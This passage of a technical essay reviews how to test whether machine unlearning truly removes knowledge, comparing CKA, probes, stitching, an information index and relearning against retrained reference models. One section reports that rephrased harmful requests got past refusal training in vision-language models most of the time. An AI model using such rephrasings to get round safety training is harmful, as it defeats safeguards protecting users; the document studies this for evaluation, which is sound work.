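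Harvey and colleagues also define a worst-case version, the lowest agreement on any target. It can never be positive, because a target with the same value for every input can't be read from centred activations. Even a model compared with itself scores zero. This limits its use for safety, even though a worst-case measure sounds well suited to it. Agreement on one chosen target is more useful, and Harvey and colleagues suggest it for comparisons that start from a specific hypothesis. Like a probe, it needs labels for the target content.

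Procrustes distance gives a somewhat stronger guarantee. A small distance implies that the two models' readouts are close on average across targets, but not necessarily for a particular target. Readouts that are close on average imply a small distance only if the representations have few effective dimensions.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) avoids averaging over targets by defining similarity through information instead of geometry. Two representations count as similar only if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. In the four-input example, the counterfactual's activation of 3 could come from input 1 or input 2, and the original's activations show which one, so the original holds one extra bit however weak its second unit's signal is. This strict definition is hard to apply to real networks because they give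 almost every picture its own activation vector, so the input can be fully identified from nearly any layer.

### Probing the edited classifiers

Gao and colleagues found that for many leading unlearning methods, a linear probe on the hidden features recovers nearly the original model's accuracy on the forgotten class. Probe results also need to be compared with those of a retrained network, because even a network retrained without airplanes has features that partly distinguish them. Yong and colleagues froze each classifier's features and trained a new linear layer on all ten classes with their original labels. On the retrained network, this probe recognised 45% of the airplanes. An edited network that also reached 45% would therefore show no sign of leftover knowledge, even though random guessing would score only 10%.

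The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the retrained and original networks remains after each edit. The CKA ranks are based on similarity to the retrained networks on airplane pictures, where 1 is the most similar.

| Model | CKA rank | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 98.2% | 100% |
| POUR-P | 2 | 83.4% | 72% |
| Amnesiac | 6 | 74.7% | 56% |
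| POUR-D | 1 | 70.2% | 47% |
| SSD | 3 | 70.2% | 47% |
| UNSIR | 7 | 54.2% | 17% |
| Boundary Shrink | 5 | 49.4% | 8% |
| SCRUB | 4 | 46.0% | 2% |
| Retrained | – | 45.1% | 0% |

The edits closest to retraining under CKA are mostly not the closest under the probe. Across the seven edits, the rank correlation between the two measures of closeness is about −0.3. With so few edits, that is compatible with no relationship, but it doesn't support using CKA in place of a probe.

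The two tests disagree partly because they measure different things. The CKA score uses only airplane pictures, so it reflects how the network arranges airplanes relative to one another, whereas the probe has to separate airplanes from the other nine classes. The results can differ widely, as they do for POUR-P. Its projection gathers typical airplane features near zero, where a probe can still pick them out easily, but CKA centres the features, which removes the information about their position.

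Boundary Shrink and UNSIR have low probe accuracy because they damaged the network's features generally. The same probe correctly classified only 85% and 24% of the other classes' pictures, respectively, compared with 98% for the retrained network. SCRUB is the only edit in the table that matches the retrained network on both airplanes and the other classes.

These figures use a single retrained network as the reference, so how much they would normally vary between seeds is unknown. The probe was also trained on 5,000 labelled airplane images, far more than someone trying to recover the class might have.

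A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not that the rest of a network could use it. *Model stitching* tests this by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map. If a network stitched from an edited classifier's early layers and the original's later layers still recognised airplanes, the edited classifier's features would still support that ability. But Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, point out that even networks that rely on different visual cues can work together when stitched. They reduce this problem by training the map on artificial inputs that the first network represents almost exactly as it does real pictures. The control would again be a retrained classifier stitched in the same way.

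### The Information Difference Index

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, build the comparison with a retrained model into the measure itself. Let $Y$ be 1 for inputs in the forget set and 0 for all others, and let $Z_\ell$ be the features at layer $\ell$. The mutual information $I(Z_\ell; Y)$ is the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about $Y$. With $u$, $r$ and $o$ for the edited, retrained and original models, the *Information Difference Index* is

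$$\text{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z^{(u)}_\ell; Y) - I(Z^{(r)}_\ell; Y)\right]}{\sum_\ell \left[I(Z^{(o)}_\ell; Y) - I(Z^{(r)}_\ell; Y)\right]}.$$

A value of 0 means the edited model's features reveal as much about the forget set as the retrained model's do, and a value of 1 means they reveal as much as the original model's do. A negative value means the edit removed more of this information than retraining would have.

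Mutual information is hard to compute exactly, so Jeon and colleagues estimate a lower bound. For each layer, they freeze the network up to that point, give the remaining layers random weights, and train them to tell forget-set inputs from the rest. This can find information that a linear probe would miss. They use only the later blocks of layers because the original and retrained models barely differ in the earlier ones.

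| Edit | One CIFAR-10 class | Five ImageNet classes | Random tenth of CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output head only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.67 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| COLA | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

SalUn changes only the weights that most affect the forget set. The head-only edit scores 1 by construction, but it took six seconds and came closest of six methods to the retrained model on membership inference. COLA, which Jeon and colleagues designed alongside the index, pulls each remaining class into a tight cluster to leave no separate region for the forgotten features. The last column uses a variant of COLA for random records. COLA's near-zero scores would be stronger evidence on a measure that Jeon and colleagues had not developed.

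In a separate check on CIFAR-10, each network got a new output head, and only that head was trained, using 2% of the data. Accuracy on the forgotten class reached at most 41% with the retrained network's features, but over 82% with the features of three edited networks, including the one edited with SalUn. The networks ranked in the same order by this accuracy as by the index.

Leftover knowledge and damage both lower a CKA score but change the index in opposite directions, so its sign helps distinguish them. A network with random weights, for example, scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10. However, the index sums differences across layers, so a surplus at one layer can cancel a deficit at another. As in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, the retrained model gets the ideal score by definition, which here is 0.

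SCRUB's results on one CIFAR-10 class, airplanes, are informative because two research groups tested it on the same architecture. Its index was −0.06, and Yong and colleagues found that its probe result was within one percentage point of retraining. Yet under CKA it was less similar to the retrained networks than the unedited original was. The low CKA score here probably doesn't mean that knowledge of airplanes can still be read from the network. The edit seems to have changed the features in some other way.

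### Relearning from five pictures

Yong and colleagues also fine-tuned several networks on five airplane pictures and counted how many epochs, or passes over those pictures, each network needed to reach 90% accuracy on unseen airplanes.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
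| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Most of the retrained networks learned to label airplanes from five pictures, although they had never seen the class before, so recovery alone is not evidence of leftover knowledge. It is evidence only if the edited network recovers faster than the retrained ones or with less damage elsewhere. SSD and POUR-D meet both conditions.

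The last column shows that the SCRUB network gets every non-airplane picture wrong, so it has probably just started answering "airplane" to nearly everything. That would take only a small change to the output head and no knowledge of airplanes. SCRUB is therefore probably not the worst case it appears to be.

CKA did not predict whether or how quickly the edited networks relearned airplanes. Of the seven edits, POUR-D had the highest CKA with the retrained networks, but it relearned airplanes faster than SSD did and in about a third of the time a retrained network needs. Amnesiac had the second-lowest CKA and never relearned them.

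The probe did not predict Amnesiac's result either, since it read the airplane label from that network more accurately than from SSD or POUR-D. The amount of data may explain why the probe and the relearning test disagree. A probe trained on thousands of labelled airplanes can combine scattered information, while the five pictures used for relearning may be too few to do so. If so, Amnesiac's edit left the airplane knowledge in the network but increased the amount of data needed to recover it, and a relearning test with 500 pictures might succeed.

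With so few runs, only the SSD result has much statistical weight. If its three runs came from separately trained and edited networks, the probability of all three beating all ten retrained networks by chance would be 1 in 286. If they were repeated attempts on a single edited network, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/11. The evidence for POUR-D is much weaker because one run failed. Ranking failures as slowest gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.15, even if its runs were independent. All three Amnesiac runs failed, as did three of the ten retrained networks. If Amnesiac resisted relearning no better than a retrained network does, three failures out of three would happen about 7% of the time.

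Four edits of one small classifier provide counterexamples to the idea that a higher CKA score means safer forgetting, but they cannot establish a general relationship, positive or negative, between CKA and relearning.

### Language models compared with their own originals

No published study appears to have used CKA or RSA to compare an unlearned text-only language model with one pretrained without the target content. The filtered biology models that O'Brien and colleagues released would make such a study possible. Existing work mostly compares each edited model with its own original.

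Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured CKA with the original in two language models of 6 and 7 billion parameters, using six unlearning methods. They call forgetting *reversible* if brief retraining restores the original performance and *irreversible* if it doesn't. The 6-billion-parameter model began with 78.9% accuracy on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. After 100 successive removal requests with gradient ascent, the outcome depended on the learning rate:

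| Learning rate | Forget and retain accuracy after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 9.1% and 6.2% | 80.0% and 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0% and 0% | 2.1% and 1.8% |

Gentle and harsh updates both ruined the model's outputs, but CKA stayed near 1 under the gentle updates and fell sharply in the deeper layers under the harsh ones. The low scores coincided with forgetting that retraining could not undo.

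This is the clearest evidence that CKA can predict recovery in a language model, but in most of the irreversible cases the model's overall performance had collapsed. Xu and colleagues use *irreversible forgetting* only for damage confined to the forget set. None of the settings they tabulate for this model qualifies, because forget accuracy never stayed low while retain accuracy returned to normal. Low CKA showed that the model was broken, but retain accuracy after relearning would have shown this too.

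A high CKA score is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues plausibly read a score near 1 as a sign that the knowledge is still there, but a model trained without a small forget set might also score near 1 against the original. Their relearning results don't settle the question either, because they retrained on the whole forget set. Some models ended up more accurate on it than the original had been, so part of the gain was new learning. Their finding that retraining on unrelated text restored the internal geometry about as well is harder to explain as new learning.

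*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem because its recovery test involves no further training. The researchers taught two models facts about invented authors, then made them unlearn the facts about 1% of these authors. Unlearning mainly changed the later layers and left the early ones largely intact. An intervention on the activations then recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Since the models could not relearn the facts during the test, most of what returned must have survived the edit.

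Two models can have a high CKA score and still behave very differently. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, trained three vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, to stop answering harmful requests in text, then tested them on harmful pictures. In LLaVA, the success rate of the harmful pictures fell from 86% to 1%, while CKA with the original model on those pictures was still 0.95. In the other five combinations of model and training direction, lower CKA went with stronger transfer between text and pictures. Each score used only 100 inputs, though with the debiased estimator.

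The lost behaviour could be recovered in all three models, whatever their CKA. When Balaji and colleagues presented harmful requests in a different form, the models failed to refuse 58–69% of them. InstructBLIP's representations had changed earliest and most, but it did only slightly better than LLaVA (58% against 69%), so a large internal change did not guarantee that the behaviour had gone. A safety classifier flagged fewer of the answers (16–39%), but human raters found that it missed many harmful ones.

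### The nearest thing to a counterfactual

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors that Xiang and colleagues extended to five languages, has a standard reference model that is fine-tuned without the authors in the forget set. *KUDA* (2026) uses this model as the ideal for forgetting but scores only the models' outputs. *Position* (2026) argues that anyone who claims unlearning in a language model should name such a reference model and report distances to it.

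Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) come closest to the missing study in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They fine-tuned vision-language models on sets of questions, trained reference models without the forget set, and produced 234 edited models. Of these, 170 kept at least 70% accuracy on the retained questions. Among those 170, 132 were closer to the reference model in accuracy than the original model was, but 159 were farther from the reference in activations, so at least 121 did both.

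Their measure is the straight-line distance between the two models' raw activations, which can grow even if no target knowledge remains. Suppose the original model is 3 units from the reference model, and an edit moves it 4 units at a right angle to the line between them. The edited model is then 5 units from the reference, even if the edit also erased some of the target content. The result confirms that a model can match the reference's accuracy without matching its activations, but it can't show what the difference consists of.

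Khan and colleagues' recovery test is more informative because it uses the same reference. When they reordered the answer options, models edited after training on shuffled options answered 25% of the forgotten science questions, compared with 6% for the reference. The 19-percentage-point difference is evidence of remaining influence that a raw recovery rate could not have provided.

That subtraction also matters for text models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that relearning consistently restores much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. But *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that TOFU's counterfactual model often answers questions about the withheld authors correctly, probably because the remaining authors resemble them.

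### Reading the three tests together

A developer with several counterfactual models should run all three tests on them and compare the edited model's results with the spread of theirs. In the table, "typical" means within that spread. For the probe, "high" means the target content is easier to read from the edited model than from the counterfactuals. For relearning, "fast" means the edited model relearns the ability sooner than the counterfactuals learn it, while keeping its other abilities.

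| Similarity | Probe | Relearning | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | Typical | No leftover content that these tests can detect | Repeat with new inputs and other layers |
| Typical | High | Fast | Target content in directions too small to affect the score | Treat the edit as failed |
| Typical | High | Typical or slow | Readable traces that are hard to use | Relearn with more examples |
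| Typical | Typical | Fast | Content that a linear probe can't read, or that lies in another layer | Probe other layers, with a more flexible probe |
| Low | High | Fast | Substantial target content remains, as with SSD | Treat the edit as failed |
| Low | High | Slow or none | Content is present but costly to recover, as perhaps with Amnesiac | Relearn with more examples |
| Low | Typical | Typical | Damage or a harmless rearrangement | Test retained abilities |
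| Low | Low | Slow or none | The edit removed more than retraining would have | Test related knowledge that should have stayed |
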